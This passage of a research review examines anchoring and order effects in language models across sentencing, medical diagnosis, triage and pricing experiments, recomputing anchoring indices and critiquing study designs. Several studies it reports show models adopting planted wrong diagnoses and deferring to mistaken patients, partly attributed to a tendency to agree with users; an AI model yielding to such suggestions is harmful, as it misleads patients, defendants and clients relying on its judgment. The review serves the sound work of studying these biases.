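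The lawyers had to treat the dice result as a prosecutor's demand and say whether it was too high or too low. Jev only received a remark about dice. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite an earlier experiment by Englich in which anchoring disappeared without this comparison question. But Bystranowski and colleagues did not find larger effects in studies that included the question, so it is unclear how much it matters. Presenting the number as a demand may matter more.

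The answer scale also limited how far Jev could move. It ran from 3 to 9 months, while some lawyers chose sentences as low as 1 month or as high as 12. The two demands in the human experiment were also 3 and 9 months, so Jev saw both numbers as possible answers on every run, whatever the dice showed. This may have diluted the effect of the dice.

A further difficulty is Jev's low confidence. TypeSafe calculates confidence as

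1 − (average distance from the most likely answer) / (average distance from the middle if all answers were equally likely)

and sets any negative result to 0. If the scale had one level for each month, the second distance would be 12/7, or about 1.71 months. Mean confidence was highest after a sum of 7, at 17.6 percent, which corresponds to an average distance of about 1.4 months from the most likely sentence. After a sum of 12 it was only 0.8 percent. Jev was therefore spreading its probability widely, and an even spread over the scale gives an implied sentence of exactly 6 months whatever the anchor is.

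When a model spreads its probability widely, the mean sentence can shift much less than the sentence it rates most likely. Suppose a model spreads 80 percent of its probability evenly and puts the other 20 percent on one sentence. If the dice move that sentence from 6 to 7.5 months, the mean rises by only 0.3 months, about the shift that Imperatrice and colleagues measured. TypeSafe itself warns that these scores are not well calibrated for working out exact values between the levels of a scale.

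Not all of the shifts were toward the anchor. The implied sentence fell as the dice sum went from 2 to 4, then generally rose from 5 upward, reaching 6.811 months at 12. The mean after a 2 was 6.338 months, higher than the mean after a 3, so an index calculated from those two sums would be −0.09. Anchoring does not predict the fall, so although the number clearly affected Jev's output, some of the effect must have another cause, such as an association between particular numbers and particular answers. The experiment had no condition without dice, so it is unclear which sums raised the sentence and which lowered it.

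The test also used only one case and one wording. The 500 repetitions make the averages for that prompt precise, but they do not show how Jev would respond to a different theft. Another result in the same paper is a reason for caution, because Jev answered a famous probability puzzle correctly in all 500 responses but an edited version incorrectly in all 500. The dice experiment is also famous, and Imperatrice and colleagues did not write an edited version of it.

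### An early guilt rating

A model's own earlier answer can also act as an anchor. If someone asks a model for a preliminary view of a case and later for a final one in the same conversation, the prompt for the second answer includes the first.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this situation with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence in either order. The model rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions it gave one rating at the end, and in the others it also gave a rating after the first block. Each model completed 720 trials with the basic instructions. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 715 ratings from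 an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople.

The table shows the mean final ratings.

| | Incriminating evidence first, one rating | Incriminating evidence first, early rating added | Exonerating evidence first, one rating | Exonerating evidence first, early rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
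| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

People and both models gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. With a single rating, the difference was 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.84 for people and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. This is an order effect, since no one suggested an answer. It is also an error by the usual standard because, as Bessis and colleagues note, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order under the rules of probability. Part of the effect in the models may come from where a passage appears in the prompt, which also changes when the evidence is reversed.

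The early rating affected GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people differently. It raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating evidence came first and by 1.27 when it came last. GPT-5.2's final rating hardly changed in the first order and rose by 0.33 in the second. People's final rating fell by 0.54 in the first order and rose by 0.39 in the second, so the early rating increased the influence of the evidence they read last.

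Bessis and colleagues mention anchoring on the model's own earlier output as a possible explanation, but it fits only part of the pattern. A model that has read only incriminating evidence should give a high first rating, which would pull the final rating up, as happened with GPT-4o. Reading only exonerating evidence first should have the reverse effect, but GPT-4o's final rating rose by even more in that order. Anchoring could explain that rise only if the first rating was above 4.77, which seems unlikely before the model had seen any incriminating evidence. In both orders, people's ratings moved in the opposite direction from what anchoring predicts.

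Another possibility is that answering twice changes the result. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing the early guilt rating with a question unrelated to guilt. A more direct test of anchoring would use a programming interface to change the model's early rating to a 2 or an 8 while keeping the evidence the same. The difference between the final ratings, divided by the 6-point difference between the early ones, would be an anchoring index. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a similar situation outside the law, in which models that grade text see an earlier score, and concludes that the earlier score compromises the independence of the new one.

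A final verdict can match an early one for reasons other than anchoring. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested nine models as jurors and compared their verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. Verdict severity was the same in 69 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models may have been sticking to a first impression, or the statements may have contained little that should have changed a verdict.

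Even a clear effect of the early rating would not show how a model responds to a prosecutor's demand. The model derived its early rating from evidence that is still in the prompt, so the rating adds no information and should get no weight of its own. A prosecutor's demand may add some, because prosecutors know how courts treat similar offences, although the demand also reflects the prosecutor's role in the trial. A model might therefore be justified in moving toward the demand but not in moving equally far toward its own early rating. The two numbers also measure different things, since the rating is a probability of guilt and the demand is a length of punishment.

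Bessis and colleagues also tried three other sets of instructions, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully before answering, or to be ready to justify its rating from the case file. None removed the order effect. The instruction to reason carefully reduced it by 0.32 points in GPT-4o, from about 1.5, but did not reliably change it in GPT-5.2. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased it by 0.39 points in GPT-5.2, roughly doubling it. In GPT-5.2, the expert and justification instructions also strengthened the effect of the early rating. The models had to reply with only a number, so these results do not show what would happen if a model wrote out its reasoning first. Bessis and colleagues excluded written reasoning on purpose because it would itself add an intermediate step.

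### Consistent sentences can still be anchored

One argument for using models in sentencing is that they are more consistent than judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers gave versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and compared their sentences with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers took this closeness as a sign that models can sentence more accurately when properly prompted.

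Low variation does not rule out anchoring. Suppose a model always imposes 40 months when the prosecutor demands 24, and 60 months when the prosecutor demands 72. It is consistent within each version of the file, but its anchoring index is 20/48, or about 0.42, the same as for the lawyers with the dice. Two defendants who had done the same thing would receive sentences 20 months apart because their prosecutors demanded different sentences. A comparison in which the model sees only one version of each file cannot detect this.

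The judges' average has a similar weakness as a measure of accuracy. In the Mainz experiment, changing the defence's demand from 27 to 75 months raised the average sentence by 17 or 18 months. Averaging evens out the differences between individual judges, but it doesn't remove an influence that pushes them all in the same direction. If a model read the same misleading demand as the judges and moved toward it as much as they did, it would match their average and appear accurate.

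The comparison with the retired judges was not designed to test anchoring, and its abstract mentions no variation in a suggested sentence. Some of its prompts were few-shot, meaning they included worked examples. If those examples included punishments, the punishments could have acted as anchors too. A researcher could check this by changing only the punishments in the examples.

### What no one has tested

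No published experiment appears to have varied a prosecutor's demand, a guideline figure or a damages claim and measured the effect on a language model. Studies of models as judges have varied other details. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, gave two older open models Polish theft cases and varied the defendant's gender, the number of children and the value of the stolen item. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) deals with the perceived virtue of the victim and with prestige. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions, while a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The same experiment with 31 US federal judges gave the opposite result. A model may therefore resist one influence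 that sways judges, but this result does not show whether it would resist a numerical anchor.

The Mainz experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. Researchers could give the model the same file with each combination of demands, and with no demand, a condition the original lacked. Some versions could attribute the figure to dice or a journalist instead of the prosecutor, to check whether the source matters. Repeated runs would help explain why the students' sentences varied more when the demands were far apart. The model's sentences would form two clusters if it sometimes copied the prosecution and sometimes the defence, but only one if it averaged the demands.

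Researchers could also test models that help lawyers. A defence attorney might upload the prosecution's closing argument and ask a model what sentence to propose to the court. If the model behaved like the attorneys in Englich's experiment, it would suggest a longer sentence when the prosecution demanded a longer one, against the client's interests.

Guideline figures need a different standard, because judges often have a legal duty to consider them. Where that duty applies, a model that ignores a correct guideline is making a mistake. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie recommend well-designed guidelines to limit the influence of irrelevant anchors. The useful test is to give a model the correct legal text along with a wrong guideline figure, such as one for a more serious offence, and check whether it follows the wrong figure.

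The form of the question may also matter. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they answered in months than when they answered in years, and awarded more compensation after learning of a legal cap on damages. A test on models should therefore ask for sentences in both units and treat a cap as a possible anchor, even though its purpose is to limit awards.

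A large damages claim could raise an award through anchoring, but it could also be informative if it reflects how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Bystranowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger claims led to larger awards but did not change how severe people thought the injury was, so the claims had not raised the awards by persuading them that the harm was greater. An experimenter could run a similar test on a model by asking for the award and the severity rating in separate conversations, so that the rating does not become an anchor for the award.

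## Initial diagnoses: medical cases with a planted suggestion

A patient's file often contains a diagnosis before the doctor responsible has reached one. It may come from a patient who looked up the symptoms, a nurse who wrote "heart failure" in the triage note, or a referring doctor. Researchers have tested how such suggestions affect language models more directly than they have tested the effect of sentencing demands. They planted wrong diagnoses in thousands of medical cases and recorded how often models adopted them.

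### Counting lost accuracy and matching errors

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues developed the method in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024), building on a 2023 paper by two of the group about patients' wrong self-diagnoses. Their test set, BiasMedQA, contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with an added sentence that favours a wrong answer.

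One question describes a 67-year-old man who has had arthritis for 16 years and now has a swollen, painful knee. His nails are pitted, a typical sign of psoriatic arthritis. The altered version adds that most colleagues favour arthritis mutilans, a rare and destructive joint disease. The other three options are rheumatoid arthritis, familial Mediterranean fever and mixed connective tissue disease.

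A diagnosis is a category, so the anchoring index does not apply. Researchers use two other measures. The first is the loss of accuracy between the original and altered versions. The second is the share of errors in the altered version that match the planted answer. Imagine that a model answers each version of the arthritis question 100 times, with these results:

| Answer | No suggestion | Arthritis mutilans suggested |
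|---|---|---|
| Psoriatic arthritis (correct) | 70 | 50 |
| Arthritis mutilans | 10 | 35 |
| The other three options | 20 | 15 |

With the suggestion, the model's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, and 35 of its 50 errors (70 percent) match the suggested diagnosis, arthritis mutilans. Without the suggestion, that diagnosis already accounts for 10 of 30 errors (33 percent). This is a fairer baseline than the 25 percent expected if errors fell evenly on the four wrong options, because arthritis mutilans is a more plausible wrong answer than, for example, familial Mediterranean fever.

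The model chose the planted answer 10 times without the suggestion and 35 times with it, and this increase is the most direct measure of the suggestion's pull. Of the 25 extra answers, 20 replaced the correct diagnosis and 5 replaced other mistakes. The two usual measures do not show this increase unless researchers also report how often the model chose the planted answer without the suggestion.

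### Seven ways to suggest an answer

Schmidgall and colleagues tested six models from 2023 with seven sentences, each of which mentions a wrong answer. They named each sentence after a bias, but none after anchoring. The table shows the average loss across models for four of the sentences.

| Label | Content of the added sentence | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | You believe most colleagues favour this answer | 24.9 |
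| Frequency | Doctors most often make this diagnosis | 18.2 |
| Recency | You recently diagnosed a similar patient with this | 12.9 |
| Confirmation | You were previously confident in this answer | 8.1 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model, with 72.7 percent on the original questions, and lost only 5.1 points on average. GPT-3.5 started at 49.7 percent and lost 17.8 points, and Llama 2 70B lost 20.1. (Schmidgall and colleagues also give an average drop of 37.4 percent for GPT-3.5. That cannot be in percentage points, because its largest drop, to 23.9 percent, was only 25.8 points.) PMC-Llama, a model trained on medical papers, lost only 9.6 points, but that does not necessarily indicate resistance, because it started at 33.4 percent and had little accuracy to lose.

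GPT-4 lost 14.0 points when the sentence referred to colleagues but only 0.2 when it referred to the model's own earlier confidence, so the model was not simply copying whichever option the sentence named. Giving more weight to colleagues is reasonable and may even justify switching to the wrong answer.

Consider a doctor who gives psoriatic arthritis a probability of 70 percent and arthritis mutilans 10 percent, and then learns that most colleagues favour arthritis mutilans. Assume that the majority is right 80 percent of the time and that its mistakes fall evenly on the other four options, at 5 percent each. The majority is then 16 times as likely to choose arthritis mutilans when it is the true diagnosis as when the true diagnosis is something else. The updated probability is

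(10 × 16) / (10 × 16 + 70 + 20) = 0.64

The doctor should now choose arthritis mutilans. If the suggestion came instead from a patient who is right only 30 percent of the time, the same calculation would give about 16 percent, and the doctor should keep the original diagnosis.

The planted answer in BiasMedQA is always wrong, but models are not given that information. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from relying on suggestions in a way that would be sensible on a real ward, where colleagues are often right. The recency result is harder to defend, since one patient's diagnosis is weak evidence about the next patient's. A fairer test would also include correct suggestions and state how often each source is right. A model that weighed the sources properly would then gain accuracy overall.

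Deference to the user is a less natural explanation here, because none of the seven sentences presents the answer as the user's own opinion. But a model could treat an odd sentence at the end of an exam question as a hint from the exam writer. Schmidgall and colleagues did not test this by comparing responses when the same answer was attributed to the user and to an absent colleague. Warnings and worked examples in the prompt recovered part of the lost accuracy in the stronger models.

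### Patients who have diagnosed themselves

In real consultations, a patient may repeat a mistaken belief and describe the symptoms in a way that supports it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated such patients with GPT-4o-mini, using the same 1,273 four-option exam cases. For each case, GPT-4o-mini first rated the wrong options and picked the one most likely to mislead. It then played a patient who believed that option throughout, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. An ordinary patient described the same case neutrally.

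The tested model talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose an answer based on the full record of the conversation. It never saw the exam text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary patient | Mistaken patient | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 |
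| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 |

All six models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. Even then, the reasoning model o1-mini did much better. Its score fell only from 87.2 to 85.1 percent when it conducted the consultation itself.

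The models' wrong answers matched the patient's belief between 46.7 percent (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 81.0 percent (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of the time. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with a chance rate of one third, because each question has three wrong options. That rate is probably too low, since they used the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief. They did not report how often the models chose that option with an ordinary patient.

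This hardly matters for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With mistaken patients, it erred in 75 percent of consultations, and 81.0 percent of those errors were the patient's own diagnosis, which is about 61 percent of all consultations with such patients. With ordinary patients it erred in only 36 percent, so the planted belief must have raised the rate of that diagnosis by at least 25 percentage points.

The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro is less certain. It gave the planted diagnosis in about 16 percent of consultations with patients who believed it. If that diagnosis made up a third of the model's errors with ordinary patients, the patient's belief raised its rate from about 9 to 16 percent. If it already made up half, the rate rose only from about 14 to 16 percent, and most of the drop in accuracy came from other wrong answers.

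Random slips do not explain the losses. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model pick its most probable tokens more often, did not help. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost another 13.3 points at the lower temperature, which suggests that the diagnosis the patient suggested had often become its most probable answer.

Zuo and colleagues describe the patient's belief as an anchor, strengthened by selective emphasis and perhaps by the model's tendency to agree with users. They changed all three at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the losses. A patient's opinion deserves some weight, but repeating it over three rounds adds no evidence.

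Another of their results suggests that agreement with the user is not the whole explanation. They asked o1-mini for a diagnosis based on finished conversations it had not taken part in. Its accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower for mistaken patients than for ordinary ones, depending on which model had conducted the interview. When o1-mini conducted the interview itself, the difference was only 2.1 points.

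Some of the damage therefore seems to happen during the interview. A model that accepts the patient's theory may ask fewer useful questions, or it may express agreement, which a later reader reasonably treats as another doctor's opinion. Zuo and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. They acknowledge that their patients held unusually firm beliefs and used textbook terms, so ordinary conversations may produce smaller losses.

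### Triage from a growing conversation

The order in which evidence arrives can also create a first impression, even if no one suggests an answer. In emergency departments, a triage nurse asks for the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), then takes vital signs and a history. Many US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which rates patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

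*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent models improve as they read more of a conversation. It used 425 simulated conversations based on hospital records and 50 that clinicians wrote. The models assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and at four later points.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the correct levels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so confusing levels 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing levels 1 and 2. These are the scores for the simulated conversations:

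| Model | Full written record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

No model improved reliably after the first four turns, and the two Qwen models became reliably worse. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not remove the plateau. The later turns contained useful information, however. When three emergency clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, read 50 of the simulated conversations and chose when to decide, they mostly waited for later turns and scored between 0.887 and 0.943. The models usually decided earlier, and the best scored 0.295.

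Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. Their evidence is that deleting later turns of the conversation barely changed the scores, whereas deleting the first four lowered the score at the first checkpoint by up to 0.21.

The other results fit this conclusion less well. If the models were holding to whatever came first, changing it should have mattered. But deleting the chief complaint had no statistically reliable effect on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemma-4-31B once they had read the rest of the conversation. Moving the complaint to the end, or shuffling all the turns, did not reliably change any of the six models' final scores on the simulated conversations.

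The models also changed their assessments in response to the later evidence, but in the wrong direction. In the four open-weight models, the average surprisal of the correct level (the negative logarithm of its probability) rose by 0.74 to 1.82 over the conversation, so its typical probability fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value. A model fixed on its first impression would have kept roughly the same probability.

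A more cautious reading is that the models are bad at turning a conversation into a triage level. They did much better with the written record and put most patients in levels 2 and 3 at every stage. Agreement scores also cannot show whether an answer moved toward an anchor, because a change that corrects one patient's level can offset a change that makes another's wrong. A direct test would vary only the opening complaint, such as heartburn or chest pain, and keep every later fact the same.

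Even then, it would be correct for the complaint to have some influence. A nurse should give it considerable weight, because the first steps of the Emergency Severity Index rely on the complaint and the initial vital signs. Deference to the patients is an unlikely explanation, since they describe symptoms and do not ask for a particular triage level.

### Why anchoring seems rare in written reasoning

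The planted diagnoses had large effects, but researchers who examine models' written reasoning report few cases of anchoring. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood disease, mostly cancers, with no planted suggestion. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the final laboratory results. In each round the model requested information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

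Claude Opus 4.6 then evaluated 1,008 pieces of reasoning from the 17 models that disclosed it in full, including its own. It tagged 93 errors in 89 of them, or 8.8 percent. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 evaluations. Anchoring was one of the most common types of error, but it was tagged in fewer than one in ten pieces of reasoning.

This figure and the matching errors in Zuo and colleagues' simulation measure different things. An experiment with a planted suggestion compares two versions of a case, so it can detect an influence that the model never mentions. An evaluator who reads one explanation can tag anchoring only if the text shows the model sticking to an early impression despite contrary evidence. A model that diagnoses arthritis mutilans because of the remark about colleagues might justify the diagnosis persuasively from the patient's symptoms and receive no tag.

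Persuasive reasoning was common in Braitsch and colleagues' cases, where 91 percent of the explanations scored 6 or more on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, although the 32 models' average accuracy was only 56 percent. The percentages also have different denominators, since Zuo and colleagues' 46.7 to 81.0 percent is a share of wrong answers and the 8.8 percent is a share of all evaluations.

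Whether a mistake is tagged as anchoring also depends on how the evaluator separates types of error. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had two people assign each of GPT-5.2's mistakes on a British medical exam to one category. In their example of anchoring, a patient with known epilepsy collapses and the heart tracing shows complete heart block, but the model diagnoses a seizure. An evaluator could equally call this premature closure (accepting a diagnosis too early) or the omission of a key finding. With no planted suggestion, GPT-5.2 was correct on 1,112 of 1,158 attempts, which left few mistakes to classify.

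Braitsch and colleagues also tracked how diagnoses changed between rounds and report pronounced anchoring. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66 percent) were still not fully correct in the last round. But this count does not show that the model kept the same diagnosis, since replacing an incomplete answer with a better but still incomplete one would also count as a failure.

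The required answer also became more specific in each round. In one case, 29 models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder called myelodysplastic syndrome in the first round. By the last round, the correct answer was acute myeloid leukaemia with a particular genetic profile and risk category. Scores fell for 26 of these models, mostly because they recognised the leukaemia but left out details of its classification. Those models had revised their diagnosis in response to the new evidence, but not completely.

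Much of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models requested too little information. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round and 1.8 in the last, where they obtained only 26 percent of the available information. A model cannot revise its diagnosis in response to a genetic test it never requested. An experimenter could separate this from anchoring by supplying the missing results and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the model had stopped requesting information too early but could still revise its diagnosis when given the evidence.

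### Comparisons with doctors

Petrova's press article *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025) reported that models can show larger biases than practising doctors. It was based on *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in NEJM AI, in which Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro with short cases designed to trigger ten biases. Each model answered as 500 different clinicians, and GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases.

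The result closest to anchoring in the paper's abstract is a primacy effect, though none of the results there is labeled as anchoring. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism, the lung clot in the earlier example, as a possible diagnosis in 100 percent of answers when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, and in 26 percent when it opened with chronic lung disease.

Both versions contain the same facts and neither suggests an answer, so this is an order effect and deference does not explain it. A model might reasonably treat the opening sentence as the main reason for the visit. The clearer mistake is omitting embolism from the other 74 percent of answers, because coughing up blood is a warning sign of embolism wherever it appears in the notes.

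The paper's strongest comparison with doctors is for framing, not anchoring. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75 percent of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12 percent when it gave death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier studies. However, those physicians did not take part in the same experiment, and the answers for all 500 personas came from one model responding to one case. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the effect, and some of its other biases were the opposite of people's. The paper therefore does not show that models anchor more than doctors.

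Some of the evidence on anchoring in doctors comes from hospital records. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied emergency patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath, 108,019 in total according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. In some cases, the reason for the visit, recorded before the doctor saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. According to the news report *Bias may affect testing for pulmonary embolism*, doctors were about a third less likely to test these patients for pulmonary embolism, although embolism was as common among them over the next 30 days as among the other patients.

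Heart failure is a good explanation for breathlessness, so fewer tests would have been sensible if patients with the note had been less likely to have an embolism. The equal rates of embolism suggest that the doctors gave the note too much weight, but only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

The two groups of patients were not alike, according to JournalFeed's *anchoring does triage information bias our workup*. In one group, 25.5 percent had earlier admissions for worsening heart failure, compared with 43.6 percent in the other. Staff probably did not mention heart failure at random. A triage nurse who writes "heart failure" may have seen something that points to it, which would give the doctor a reason to take the note seriously. Some of the tests counted as embolism tests also have other uses.

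Replying to critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier research on anchoring had focused on numbers and that controlled experiments would be useful. Such experiments are easy to run on language models. A researcher could give a model two versions of the same record, both listing heart failure in the medical history but only one mentioning it in the triage note, and ask which tests to order. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests a released product with a similar comparison within each case.

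Such a comparison avoids the differences between patients in the hospital data. To rule out the nurse's judgment as an explanation too, one version could state that the software copied the phrase automatically from the medical history. The phrase would then add no information, so any reduction in testing for embolism would be an error.

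## Listed prices and forecasts: pricing scenarios and market data

Houses eventually sell and companies report their earnings, so market data can show whether moving toward a suggested figure made an estimate better or worse. No later event shows whether a prison sentence was the right length. Experiments with invented products also have no real outcome to check estimates against, but they let researchers choose the suggested figure.

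### Property professionals and a proposed price

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, asked 170 Polish property professionals, including valuers, brokers and managers, to price an apartment from a short description. The description gave no location and ended with a "proposed property price" of either 139,000 or 295,000 zlotys. The mean valuation was 195,882 zlotys in the group that saw the lower price and 267,508 in the group that saw the higher one. The anchoring index is

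(267,508 − 195,882) / (295,000 − 139,000) ≈ 0.46

A few very high valuations, up to 550,000 zlotys, raised the second mean. With medians instead of means, the index is 0.40.

Only five experts valued the apartment without a proposed price, and their mean valuation was 217,000 zlotys. Compared with that figure, the high price raised valuations by about 50,500 zlotys and the low price reduced them by about 21,100. But five people are a weak baseline, and 54 percent of the high-price group held a valuation licence, compared with 38 percent of the low-price group.

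Kazak and colleagues found no correlation between experience and valuation error, and concluded that experience did not protect people from anchoring. But for this test they pooled the respondents who saw a low price with those who saw a high one. If a low price pulls one valuer down and a high price pulls another up, their errors cancel out. A better test would compare the gap between the two groups' valuations among experienced respondents with the same gap among inexperienced ones.

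It is also unclear how much of the shift was a mistake. An asking price is partly informative because sellers know things about a home that a short description omits, but they also have a reason to ask for more than the home is worth. By the weighting formula used earlier for the house, a weight of 0.46 on the asking price is correct if that price is only slightly less reliable than the valuer's own estimate. That could be true for an apartment whose location is not given. Kazak and colleagues had set both prices six standard deviations from the mean of the five experts' answers, but the respondents did not know this.

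Arbitrary numbers can also affect property valuations, where their influence is clearly an error. Kazak and colleagues cite an 1875 property survey in Istanbul in which door numbers influenced the appraisals.

### Launch prices for a smartwatch and a T-shirt

In a small test reported in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), five models set the launch price of a new smartwatch, 20 times with a low anchor and 20 times with a high one. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price every time, with either anchor.

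These two conditions account for all 200 queries, so none was run without an anchor, and it is unclear which anchor changed GPT-4o's answers. The other three models could also have been affected, even though their answers were identical. Retail prices tend to fall on a few familiar values, such as 199 or 249 dollars. An anchor could make one of these more probable without making it the most probable, and a model that nearly always gives its most probable answer would show no change.

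In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) ran a much larger experiment that did include a condition without a suggestion. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The brief gave the $12 unit cost, the target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. Across 1,000 runs without a suggestion, the mean price was $63.71 for Claude and $56.97 for GPT.

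In the other runs, the prompt included a sentence saying that a source, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a particular price as the right one. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested eight prices and seven sources, with 300 runs for each combination. They set the five middle prices relative to each model's usual recommendation, so those prices differ between models. The table shows the average shift across all sources, compared with the runs without a suggestion.

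| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Shift in Claude's mean price | Shift in GPT's mean price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

The anchoring index depends heavily on which pair of suggested prices is used to calculate it. With suggestions about 20 percent below and above the usual price, the index is 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT. It falls to 0.14 and 0.41 with suggestions about 55 percent away, and to 0.04 and 0.12 with suggestions of $10 and $160. The gap between 0.13 for GPT-4o's smartwatch prices and 0.46 for the Polish professionals is therefore weak evidence of whether models or people anchor more.

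Both models sensibly gave less weight to implausible suggestions. When the suggested price was below the cost of making the shirt, Claude's recommendation barely changed, but GPT's fell by more than five dollars, which is hard to defend.

The source of the suggestion also mattered. The next table gives the index for five of the sources, calculated from Cohen and Hage-Youssef's results for suggestions roughly 20 percent below and above the usual price.

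| Source of the suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| An intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| The user's manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both models gave McKinsey's price more weight than the intern's, as a sensible adviser might. But the T-shirt has no correct price, so there is no way to tell how much weight each source deserved. It is also unclear how far an arbitrary number would have moved the models' answers, because no version attributed the price to a random-number generator. These runs do not measure deference to the user, because no version presented the price as the user's own opinion.

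Anchoring does not explain all of the changes in GPT's recommended prices. When the intern suggested $58, close to GPT's usual price, GPT's mean recommendation rose by $6.07 to about $63, well above the suggestion. GPT may have treated an intern's figure as probably too low. Part of the $5.55 rise after the absurd suggestion of $1,000 may therefore also be due to the presence of a suggestion rather than its size.

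If uncertainty strengthens anchoring, a vaguer brief should make the models more responsive to suggestions. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this with two vaguer briefs, one that replaced exact figures with ranges and one that left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. They concluded that the effect was largely unchanged, although the index rose slightly in all four comparisons, from 0.45 to 0.49 and 0.51 for Claude and from 0.69 to 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT. Without a suggestion, the models' prices varied about as much as with the original brief, and GPT's varied slightly less. The vaguer briefs may therefore not have made the models much less certain, in which case they were not a strong test of the prediction.

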